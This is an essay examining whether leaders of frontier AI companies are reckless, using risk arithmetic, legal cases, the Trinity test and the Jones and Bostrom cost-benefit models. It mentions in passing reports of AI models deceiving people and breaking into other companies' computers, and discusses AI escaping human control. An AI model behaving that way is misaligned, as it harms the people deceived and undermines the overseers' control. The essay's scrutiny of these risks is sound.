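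But the same duties encourage lawyers to list everything, because a company may be sued if a danger it omitted materialises, while listing a remote one does it little harm. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, said that sprawling lists of risks are common in these filings, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company also has a reason to soften the wording, because it wants people to buy its shares. The length and tone of the list are therefore not good guides to what the signatories think.

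The law also covers only harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. In the filing's passages about runaway AI, the company warned of damage to its reputation, new regulation and lost business.

The S-1 is therefore strong evidence that the people who approved it knew about the danger. They could hardly say afterwards that nobody had told them the models were becoming harder to check. The filing is weak evidence of how likely any one of them thought extinction was, because directors with very different estimates could all sign the same list of risks.

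### The dilemma of belief or deception

Critics would be too hasty to infer either that the leaders are reckless if they believe their warnings or that they are deceiving the public if they don't.

Belief alone does not make anyone reckless, since it leaves open how much risk a leader's own decisions add and whether anything justifies it.

A person who lacks a firm belief isn't necessarily lying, either. Many of these estimates are very loose. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team said that his p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. People who give ranges this wide are admitting that they don't know. It would be unfair to hold either man to the top of his range, or to treat its width as proof that he wasn't worried.

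Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their companion that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they really expect can all differ. They cite Altman's 2015 quip about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first, and find no grief or horror in it. They guess that some executives had heard the arguments and would have looked foolish to their friends for ignoring them, but never imagined their own families dying.

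A person can be reckless about a risk without dreading it, but he must know about it. A smoker who says that cigarettes will probably kill him may never have pictured the hospital ward, but he knows the risk. If an executive warned of catastrophe only for effect and didn't expect one at all, he was not aware of the risk in the sense that recklessness requires.

Leaders also change their minds. One who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023 and at 2% in 2025 may have been honest both times. To judge whether he was reckless in releasing a particular model, we need to know what he believed at the time, and an old interview is weak evidence of that.

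Both halves of the dilemma can also be true at once. Suppose a leader tells an audience that the risk of extinction is 20% when he thinks it is 2%. He has deceived the audience, yet he is still aware of a risk that most people would call substantial. Similarly, the executives Coxon described would believe in the danger while misleading the public about how much it frightened them.

Or the leaders may be sincere and wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He suspects that the companies pursue them because of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, the leaders are neither lying nor exposing anyone to extinction. They might still deserve blame for accepting a risk they believed was real. Someone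 who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, thinking that one of its six chambers is loaded, shows a terrible disregard for the stranger's life even if the gun is empty.

The dilemma is more useful against a leader who is inconsistent about the danger. If he cites it when he asks governments for regulation, he can't dismiss it as loose talk when someone asks him to justify his own company's work.

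### Four leaders and one system

Suppose four companies have built the same dangerous system and differ only in their leaders. Carrying on would add the same unjustified risk of catastrophe in each case, so comparing the leaders can show what awareness adds to blame.

- The warner believes the system could kill everyone, says so in public and carries on.
- The denier has heard the arguments, rejects them and carries on.
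- The incurious leader has never looked into the question and carries on.
- The quitter believes and says the same as the warner, and stops.

Under the American scheme of fault, a leader who warns of catastrophe and proceeds anyway is reckless, while one who denies the danger is at most negligent. This ranking is reasonable because the leader who gave the warning saw the strongest reason to stop and acted against it, while the one who denied the danger was wrong about the facts but saw no catastrophe to prevent.

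How much this helps the denier depends on how he reached his view. If he studied the evidence carefully, listened to the best critics and still came to the wrong conclusion, he may deserve little blame. But a chief executive has a lot to gain from finding the arguments unconvincing. The companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, who insisted that the lead was safe and poisoned himself with it. If the denier avoided the evidence because he suspected the critics were right, he was aware of the risk when he did so. Many philosophers would trace his blame to that choice, and courts often treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as a form of knowledge.

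The denier may also be more dangerous, because he sees no point in burdensome precautions and tells the public there is nothing to fear. A passenger in a car with bad brakes might well prefer a driver who knows about them, since he will at least drive slowly.

The incurious leader resembles the boys in *R v G*, except that they were children and he runs a company full of researchers he could ask. His position gives him a duty to find out, and the duty grows with the number of people he could harm. If he has never asked because he doesn't care about the people he could harm, he shows what Duff calls practical indifference, and on Duff's view he is as reckless as a leader who warns of catastrophe. A rule that treated him as less reckless would let leaders reduce their blame by refusing to read their own safety reports.

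Neither the denier nor the incurious leader is always more to blame. The denier has at least considered the arguments, which counts in his favour if he did so fairly. If he didn't, he is probably worse, because he came closer to the truth and then reassured other people. Both have less excuse after the warner has spoken. When the heads of three rival companies signed a statement about extinction, they gave everyone else in the business a clear reason to look into the risk.

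The quitter is more aware of the danger than the denier or the incurious leader, but less to blame than either. Awareness is not a fault in itself, and it led Coxon to do the right thing and resign. Although he was never a leader, he still bears some blame, because resigning did not undo the three years he had spent helping to train models at two companies.

The warner and the quitter know the same things, so awareness can't explain why one is more to blame than the other. The warner is more to blame here only because carrying on adds an unjustified risk. If his company's presence made a catastrophe less likely, he might be right to stay, and the quitter might have made things worse by leaving.

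## How large a risk one company's decision adds

When Amodei puts the chance that things go really badly at 25%, he is estimating what will happen to the world, presumably assuming that Anthropic carries on. He is not estimating how much Anthropic adds to the risk, just as a motorist can be right that one person in a hundred dies on the roads without saying how dangerous his own driving is.

The charge of recklessness depends instead on the added risk:

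added risk = P(catastrophe if the company proceeds) − P(catastrophe if it stops)

Suppose a leader puts the chance of extinction at 12% if his company proceeds and 11.5% if it stops. The added risk is half a percentage point, which across 8 billion people comes to 40 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction that 40 million people will die. Most probably the decision makes no difference to anyone's survival, but there is a 1 in 200 chance that it causes everyone's death.

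A leader with a high p(doom) may therefore add less risk than one who sounds calm. If the calmer leader thinks the chance of extinction is 3% with his company and 0.5% without it, he believes he is adding 2.5 percentage points, five times as much as the first leader.

Estimating the chance of extinction with and without a company, then subtracting, is a poor way to find the risk it adds. Someone who can't say whether that chance is 5% or 50%, as Shane Legg once couldn't, can't detect a half-point difference between two such guesses. A company's leader would do better to ask directly what the company changes. It might bring dangerous systems forward by some months or push rivals to hurry. It might also do safety research that nobody else would do, which would lower the risk.

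Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, came closer than most to a causal estimate. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he expected AI to be involved in almost any future catastrophe because people would be using it for everything. He therefore asked whether the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and put the chance at about 2%. He gave a similar or higher probability that the race would play a central role in saving humanity. If both figures were 2%, the race might add nothing to the overall chance of extinction. His estimates were for the race as a whole, so they don't show how much risk any one company adds.

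The risks that individual companies add may not add up to the risk from the whole industry, either. For example, three companies might be building much the same system. If only one of them stopped, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 12% to 11.5%, because the other two would carry on. If all three stopped, it would fall to 2%. The three companies together would then add ten percentage points of risk, even though each adds only half a point by itself. The low figure for each company therefore shouldn't reassure the public, though whether a leader can defend himself by pointing to his rivals is a separate question.

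### Multiplying small chances by enormous harms

Häggström does the same arithmetic with a much smaller probability. If GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, its release would cause 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks is a terrible harm for one product to cause. But he doesn't conclude from this alone that such a risk is forbidden, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm can lead to absurd results. The classic example is Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

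The problem gets worse if the calculation includes people not yet born. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people may yet live on Earth, which raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Under Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, the same reasoning would make it wrong even to cross a street. Häggström now thinks the argument doesn't need future generations, since the deaths of everyone alive today would already be a great loss.

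The physicist Adrian Kent defends multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined a fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had argued from astronomical evidence that the probability was below 1 in 50 million, and described this as safe. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it obvious that the authorities would never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argued that people are normally averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain. The head of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication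 "absurd".

Kent stressed that the 120 was only an upper limit. The physicists had shown that the risk was no higher than 1 in 50 million, and it may well have been zero.

Häggström's warning carries little weight when the risk is half a percentage point. People fasten seat belts and insure their houses against smaller chances, and this isn't considered falling for Pascal's Wager. The warning matters much more if a leader sincerely believes his company adds a one-in-a-billion risk.

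### How the risk accumulates

A leader who approves models one at a time can take a total risk that he would never have accepted in a single decision. If each release carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 2% per release, the total passes 50% at the 35th release. At 0.5%, it passes 50% at the 139th. Häggström points out that the count has to include every company's models.

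The formula assumes that the risk is the same each time and that surviving one release is no evidence about the next. Neither assumption is very realistic. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce power-seeking models, then each safe release is some evidence that the methods work. But each model is more capable than the last, so the safety of weaker models is little evidence that the first one able to take control will be safe. The calculation still shows why "only 2%" is a poor rule for a decision that companies will make again in a few months.

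### What counts as substantial

Judges rarely put a percentage on a risk of death, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania did in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). James Malone, 17, suggested a game of "Russian Poker" to his friend William Long, 13. Malone held a revolver with one cartridge in its five chambers to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed Long. Malone said that he had loaded the chamber next to the firing position and hadn't expected the gun to go off. The court accepted that he never meant to kill Long but upheld his conviction for second-degree murder, because three pulls made the fatal consequences "at least sixty per cent certain".

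If the cartridge was equally likely to be in any chamber, the three pulls together carried a risk of 3 in 5, and each pull alone carried less. The risk was 1 in 5 on the first pull, 1 in 4 on the second if the first didn't fire, and 1 in 3 on the third if neither had fired.

A risk can be reckless even if it is lower than 60%. Malone's crime was murder, which is more serious than recklessness, and pulling the trigger once, with a 20% chance of firing, would surely have been reckless too. The reason for taking a risk also matters. The court called what Malone did "uncalled-for", while a surgeon with a good reason to operate may take a far higher risk than he did.

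The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared what the AI companies are doing to Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. One loaded chamber in six is a risk of about 17%, within the 10 to 25% range Amodei gave in 2023. But that range was for the world as a whole, so the comparison fits the industry better than any one company. If a company adds half a percentage point, the equivalent is one bullet in 200 chambers. Imposing that risk on a stranger for fun would still be outrageous, though the companies would reply that this is not their motive.

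In a February 2023 post, *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson introduced his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. Häggström won't name his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

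With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. A leader can't make that risk acceptable by announcing that his Faust parameter is 2%, because he has no right to set the limit himself.

Safety regulators allow much smaller risks. Kent cites British rules for the disposal of solid nuclear waste, which required the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to be below 1 in 100,000. Operators had to keep reducing that risk until it was below 1 in a million. Airliner designers aim for each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours.

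If a company adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction over ten years, each person on Earth faces an extra risk of dying of about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is 50 times the upper limit for people living near a waste site.

Kent thinks the limit should also fall as the number of potential victims rises. An accident at a waste site would typically kill fewer than ten people, so he calculates that a risk of killing everybody ought to be well below one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. He concedes that this might be too strict once benefits are weighed. It is certainly too strict as a test of recklessness, because a person can fall short of an ideal safety standard without departing grossly from acceptable conduct. The comparison with the waste site's neighbours is more damaging, because it requires only that a company treat each person as carefully as the nuclear industry had to.

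A one-in-a-million risk is the hard case because, spread over ten years, it would easily pass the waste rule for any individual, yet it means 8,000 expected deaths.

### The Trinity test

According to a famous but disputed account, a leader of the Manhattan Project set almost exactly that limit. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist, studied the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely, as he told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In another interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared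 He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

Teller had Emil Konopinski study the question in more depth at Los Alamos. The physicists concluded that hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look worse.

The written warning that Häggström cites comes from a 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The test was the year before, so the report can't be evidence of what anyone had read in July 1945. Bethe insisted it was absolutely clear before the test that the atmosphere would not catch fire, and said the possibility never crossed his mind as he watched. He said Enrico Fermi was joking to relieve the tension when he offered to take bets on it just beforehand. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of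 the test, also treats the bets as a joke.

Others seem to have been less certain. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. He was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

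The numerical limit comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes her account. Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

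Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. But he infers that Compton probably did say it, because Compton apparently never corrected the article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up off the top of his head. If Kent is right about Compton's silence, that explanation is more plausible than a misunderstanding by Buck.

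The figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the danger, though it may well record how much danger Compton was prepared to accept.

Bomb designers could calculate carefully and still be badly wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A leader who relies on a calculation that puts a risk at one in a billion also has to consider the chance that the calculation is wrong, which may be far greater.

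### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies building superintelligence to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He has estimated the danger at 90%. Konopinski could rely on well-tested laws about how hot gas loses energy, but nobody has comparable laws for how a superintelligent machine would behave.

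In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine how a forecaster might justify such figures and conclude that the figures are little better than guesses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical theory and thousands of smaller impacts to extrapolate from, but AI forecasters have neither. They have to rely on their own judgement, and they disagree enormously.

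The disagreement was clear in a forecasting tournament in late 2022, in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the general forecasters' was 0.38%. A high estimate from the experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the general forecasters.

A good record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million predictions to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who always exaggerates remote dangers can therefore look like an excellent forecaster for his whole career.

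This is a strong argument against treating anyone's p(doom) as a measurement, but a weaker defense of the leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the figures in public policy, where a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Recklessness also depends on what the risk-taker believed, so a leader who thinks there is a 10% chance of killing everyone isn't excused because the figure is only a hunch.

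Uncertainty about the risk isn't a reason to go ahead, either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader replied beneath the essay that if forecasts are unreliable, they should be less confident of that too. If nobody can tell whether a car's brakes will fail once in ten trips or once in ten thousand, the driver has no right to assume the better figure. Häggström holds for the same reason that developers must show the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Both views could be right, because the question of who must justify a law is separate from Häggström's question of who must justify exposing other people to danger.

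The objection is strongest against claims about small differences in risk. People can reasonably say that advanced AI is dangerous without giving a number, but a claim that one company adds exactly half a percentage point to the risk is hard to take seriously. A critic can more easily defend a claim about cause, such as that a company's release led two rivals to cut their testing short.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they reject the idea of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect it to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want evidence on whether AI will speed up its own development, and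 think society's resilience to harm should become central to managing the risks. A government could follow that advice without settling on a probability of extinction.

### Risks that are not real

If no superintelligence is about to escape human control, some leaders may believe in a risk that does not exist. They would resemble a man who fires an empty revolver at a stranger, believing that one chamber is loaded. Legal theorists disagree about whether such a man is reckless.

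Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think he is. In their view, blame depends on the risk a person believes he is imposing on others and his reasons for imposing it. They doubt there is an "actual" risk for a court to find. Someone who knew everything would know whether the gun was going to fire, so for that person the probability would be one or zero. Risk exists only relative to what somebody knows, and they think what matters is what the risk-taker knows.

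Their opponents reply that a person can't disregard a risk that isn't there. The American definition of recklessness refers to disregarding a "risk", which most naturally means a real one, and the man with the empty gun put nobody in danger. Alexander and Ferzan's view also has the awkward consequence that someone who steps on a crack in the pavement, sincerely believing this has a 10% chance of breaking his neighbour's back, is as reckless as someone who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber in ten.

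A sensible compromise is to ask what risk the evidence supported at the time. It supported a danger from the revolver if the man had good reason to think it was loaded, but never from the crack in the pavement. If Bethe is right, Compton is closer to the man on the pavement, because by 1945 the best calculations had ruled ignition out and, Bethe recalled, Compton had not seen them. If Compton believed the risk was three in a million and went ahead, that may reflect on his character, but he did not expose anyone to a danger that the evidence supported.

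AI leaders have no calculation that rules out a loss of control, and their own researchers report models that deceive people and break into other companies' computers. The evidence they have now supports some risk, though not any particular percentage, even if superintelligence later proves impossible.

A leader may also make the opposite mistake and be convinced that his company makes the world safer when it makes it more dangerous. He is then imposing a risk he does not know about, which could make him negligent but not reckless.

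## Whether the expected benefits justify the risk

A leader whose company adds to the risk of catastrophe can still answer the charge of recklessness by showing that the risk is worth taking. Defenders of rapid AI development argue that it is, because nearly all of us will die of something that a superintelligent machine might cure. The surgeon in the Model Penal Code's example could make a similar argument.

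### What the benefits might be

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that biomedical research will probably produce AI's biggest humanitarian benefits, including treatments for diseases that doctors have never treated successfully. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, and possibly much longer lives. He also discusses annual economic growth of 10 to 20%.

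Nick Bostrom adds that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help governments avoid wars and defend people against engineered diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that going without one isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

If these hopes are realistic, they would justify taking some risk. The difficulty is to say how much.

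### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones models an AI that makes people 10% richer every year, compared with the 2% a year that Americans have been used to. Each year of using it also carries a chance of killing everyone, so society has to decide how many years to run it.

Jones considers yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, and says he made both figures up. To compare the risk with the growth, he needs to put a dollar value on life. Economists commonly value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should switch the AI on. At a 2% risk, the loss rises to 12%, and society should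 never switch it on.

Society should continue as long as δ × *v* < *g*, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life eventually becomes worth that much because, as people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying.

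How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, whether a person starts with $20,000 or $20 million. In that case, the model implies that people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich. Their chance of surviving that long is about 67%, so the model justifies about a 1-in-3 chance of human extinction.

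If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of about 2%.

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, on the day it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for several kinds of benefit:

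| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption makes little difference when γ is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling. If death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6, a life of unlimited riches scores only 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify up to a 1-in-7 chance of death. But on Jones's assumptions, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large, about 7%.

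Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more. In Jones's model, a person's second century is as good as the first, apart from a discount for being further away, whereas a second car is worth less than the first. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and, with γ at 2 and growth at 10%, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

A leader who promises only prosperity therefore has a weak case for accepting a 10% risk of extinction, unless γ is close to 1. Jones finds that assumption unappealing because it would justify almost any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. A leader who can credibly promise to double the human lifespan has a much better case.

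Jones doesn't claim to have settled whether to shut AI down. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he accepts that many people would think it worse. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results, and said the corrected version made a pause the best choice in some cases.

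### Bostrom's case for people alive now

Stuart Russell compares developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects to this comparison and prefers one with a heart patient's choice between a dangerous operation and a disease that will eventually be fatal.

His simplest calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone would lengthen the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

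Bostrom acknowledges that most people wouldn't accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore also tries versions in which extra years gradually lose value and people care less about the distant future. In one version, where life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is still best at a 50% risk if safety research is making no progress. At an 80% risk, never launching is best.

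In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström strongly objected that the paper leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best if future people count. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown a dangerous conclusion while still spreading it. He also doubts that ordinary people want what the calculation implies they should want. He guesses that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

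In the discussion beneath the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that a count of life-years misses people's desire for their children to be happy and the world not to end. A commenter called habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The paper's arithmetic requires at least a 3% chance of success, so it wouldn't have justified every such gamble, but a generation that gambled at 3% odds would probably have had no descendants. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that the calculation includes only long life and death, and omits a future in which a few powerful people use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude.

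Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only the interests of living people matter, and that working out what one moral view implies is normal in philosophy. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does little to help a leader who wants to use its conclusion. The leader would have to show that nothing Bostrom left out would change that conclusion.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. He then considers waiting. Each year of delay allows safety researchers to reduce the risk, but some people die who might have been saved. His formula for the best delay is

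*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

The eight-month answer depends heavily on how Bostrom models death. He gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the near future. If 170,000 of the world's 8 billion people die each day, the true chance is about 1 in 130 a year. Using that figure in his formula increases the delay from eight months to about eleven years. The correct delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise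 as they age, but the case for hurrying is still weaker than his table suggests.

Bostrom recommends that developers finish building the AI system quickly but then be ready to pause before releasing it widely, because he thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. A leader who relies on Bostrom's account of the benefits should take the pause seriously too.

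### Losing the benefits or postponing them

Whether the expected benefits of launching a superintelligent system justify the risk depends heavily on what happens after a company decides not to launch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company controls the only such system. Launching it today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, and success would give people 200 years of life. If the company waits ten years, the risk falls to 5%.

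Launching today is far better than never launching. People alive now would swap 40 remaining years for a 90% chance of 200 years. Counting future generations doesn't change this, because they too would swap lives of perhaps 80 years for a 90% chance of 200.

If the alternative is to launch in ten years, the answer depends on whether future people count. Launching today means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Waiting means about 620 million deaths from ordinary causes, then a 5% chance of killing the remaining 7.4 billion, for a total of about 990 million expected deaths. Launching now is therefore slightly better for people alive today. But if another 100 billion people would be born should humanity survive, halving the risk saves 5 billion of those future lives on average, far more than the 190 million expected deaths that waiting adds among people alive today.

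| If the company doesn't launch today | Only people alive now count | Future generations count too |
|---|---|---|
| No one ever launches | Launch today | Launch today |
| It launches in ten years at 5% risk | Launch today | Wait |
| It launches in ten years at 1% risk | Wait | Wait |

The usual argument for delay is that the harm of postponing cures for people alive now is negligible compared with the loss of everyone who might live later. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out this argument and then disputes it. The last row of the table shows that the argument for delay can succeed without counting future generations, if waiting makes the system safe enough.

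The same dependence appears in Jones's model. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. But the second result assumes that a society that rejects AI keeps its old death rate for ever. If it could adopt a safer AI twenty years later, almost all of those future people would get the longer lives anyway.

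Bostrom warns that a short government moratorium might become a permanent ban, especially if the public came to see superintelligence itself as shameful, or if a worldwide agreement left nowhere for the work to continue. People might also keep putting off the launch, and a war or an engineered pandemic might happen before it.

These dangers apply much less to a company that slows down by itself. Bostrom finds that kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that the leading company's advantage is only a few months. When Amodei argues that other companies would build the technology nearly as fast if one held back, he also implies that they would deliver the cures nearly as soon. By that reasoning, his company adds little to either the risk or the benefits, so he can't weigh all of AI's benefits against only his company's share of the danger.

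While a more powerful model is delayed, people can still use existing ones. Bostrom says that if less advanced AI or ordinary medical research produced effective treatments for ageing, the best date for launching superintelligence might be much later. Cures are also delayed for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he proposes reforms to shorten it. Cutting a year from that process could make up for delaying a model by a year to make it safer.

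The comparison with surgery therefore helps the companies less than it seems to. Some patients need an operation today. But if a patient is stable and a much safer operation will be available next year, the fact that the disease would eventually be fatal doesn't justify operating now.

### Whose calculation it is

Jones and Bostrom weigh the benefits and risks to society. A chief executive's position is different because his company collects the revenue if the gamble succeeds, while everyone shares the loss if it fails. Amodei writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that a prize this large makes it very hard for civilisation to place any restraint on the technology.

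Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens the financial motive, but the remaining fifth could still be an enormous fortune, and the pledge doesn't reduce the appeal of fame or influence. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does, and fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. Häggström relies mainly on the rousing final paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

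People with a stake in the answer can still be right, just as a surgeon who charges by the operation may be right that a patient needs one. But self-interest is especially dangerous here because so many of the inputs are guesses. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the result from 40 years of AI to none, and raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. A leader could reach the conclusion he wanted without lying, just by finding the convenient figures more plausible.

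Whether the benefits justify the risk depends partly on value judgments. A leader who decides that a much longer life is worth a 10% chance of an early death is putting a value on other people's lives, and his own standards don't settle whether the risk is justified. Whether he would need their permission even if his judgment were right is a separate question.

The leaders' own circumstances are a poor guide to how much risk is worth accepting. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch. A wealthy executive who considered only his own comfort might therefore be too cautious, though his ambition could also make him too bold.

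Amodei accepts that companies shouldn't be the only judges. In his June essay, he proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models and that governments be able to block a release if the danger is unacceptable. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. They would independently check a company's estimate of risk but not its estimate of benefit, and the company would not have to show that going ahead now is better than waiting.

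No leader of a frontier AI company appears to have published a calculation of this kind. Amodei has written one long essay about the benefits of AI and another about its dangers, but neither weighs a probability of catastrophe against the good his company would do by proceeding. Altman has given reasons to keep building but has not said how much risk they would justify.

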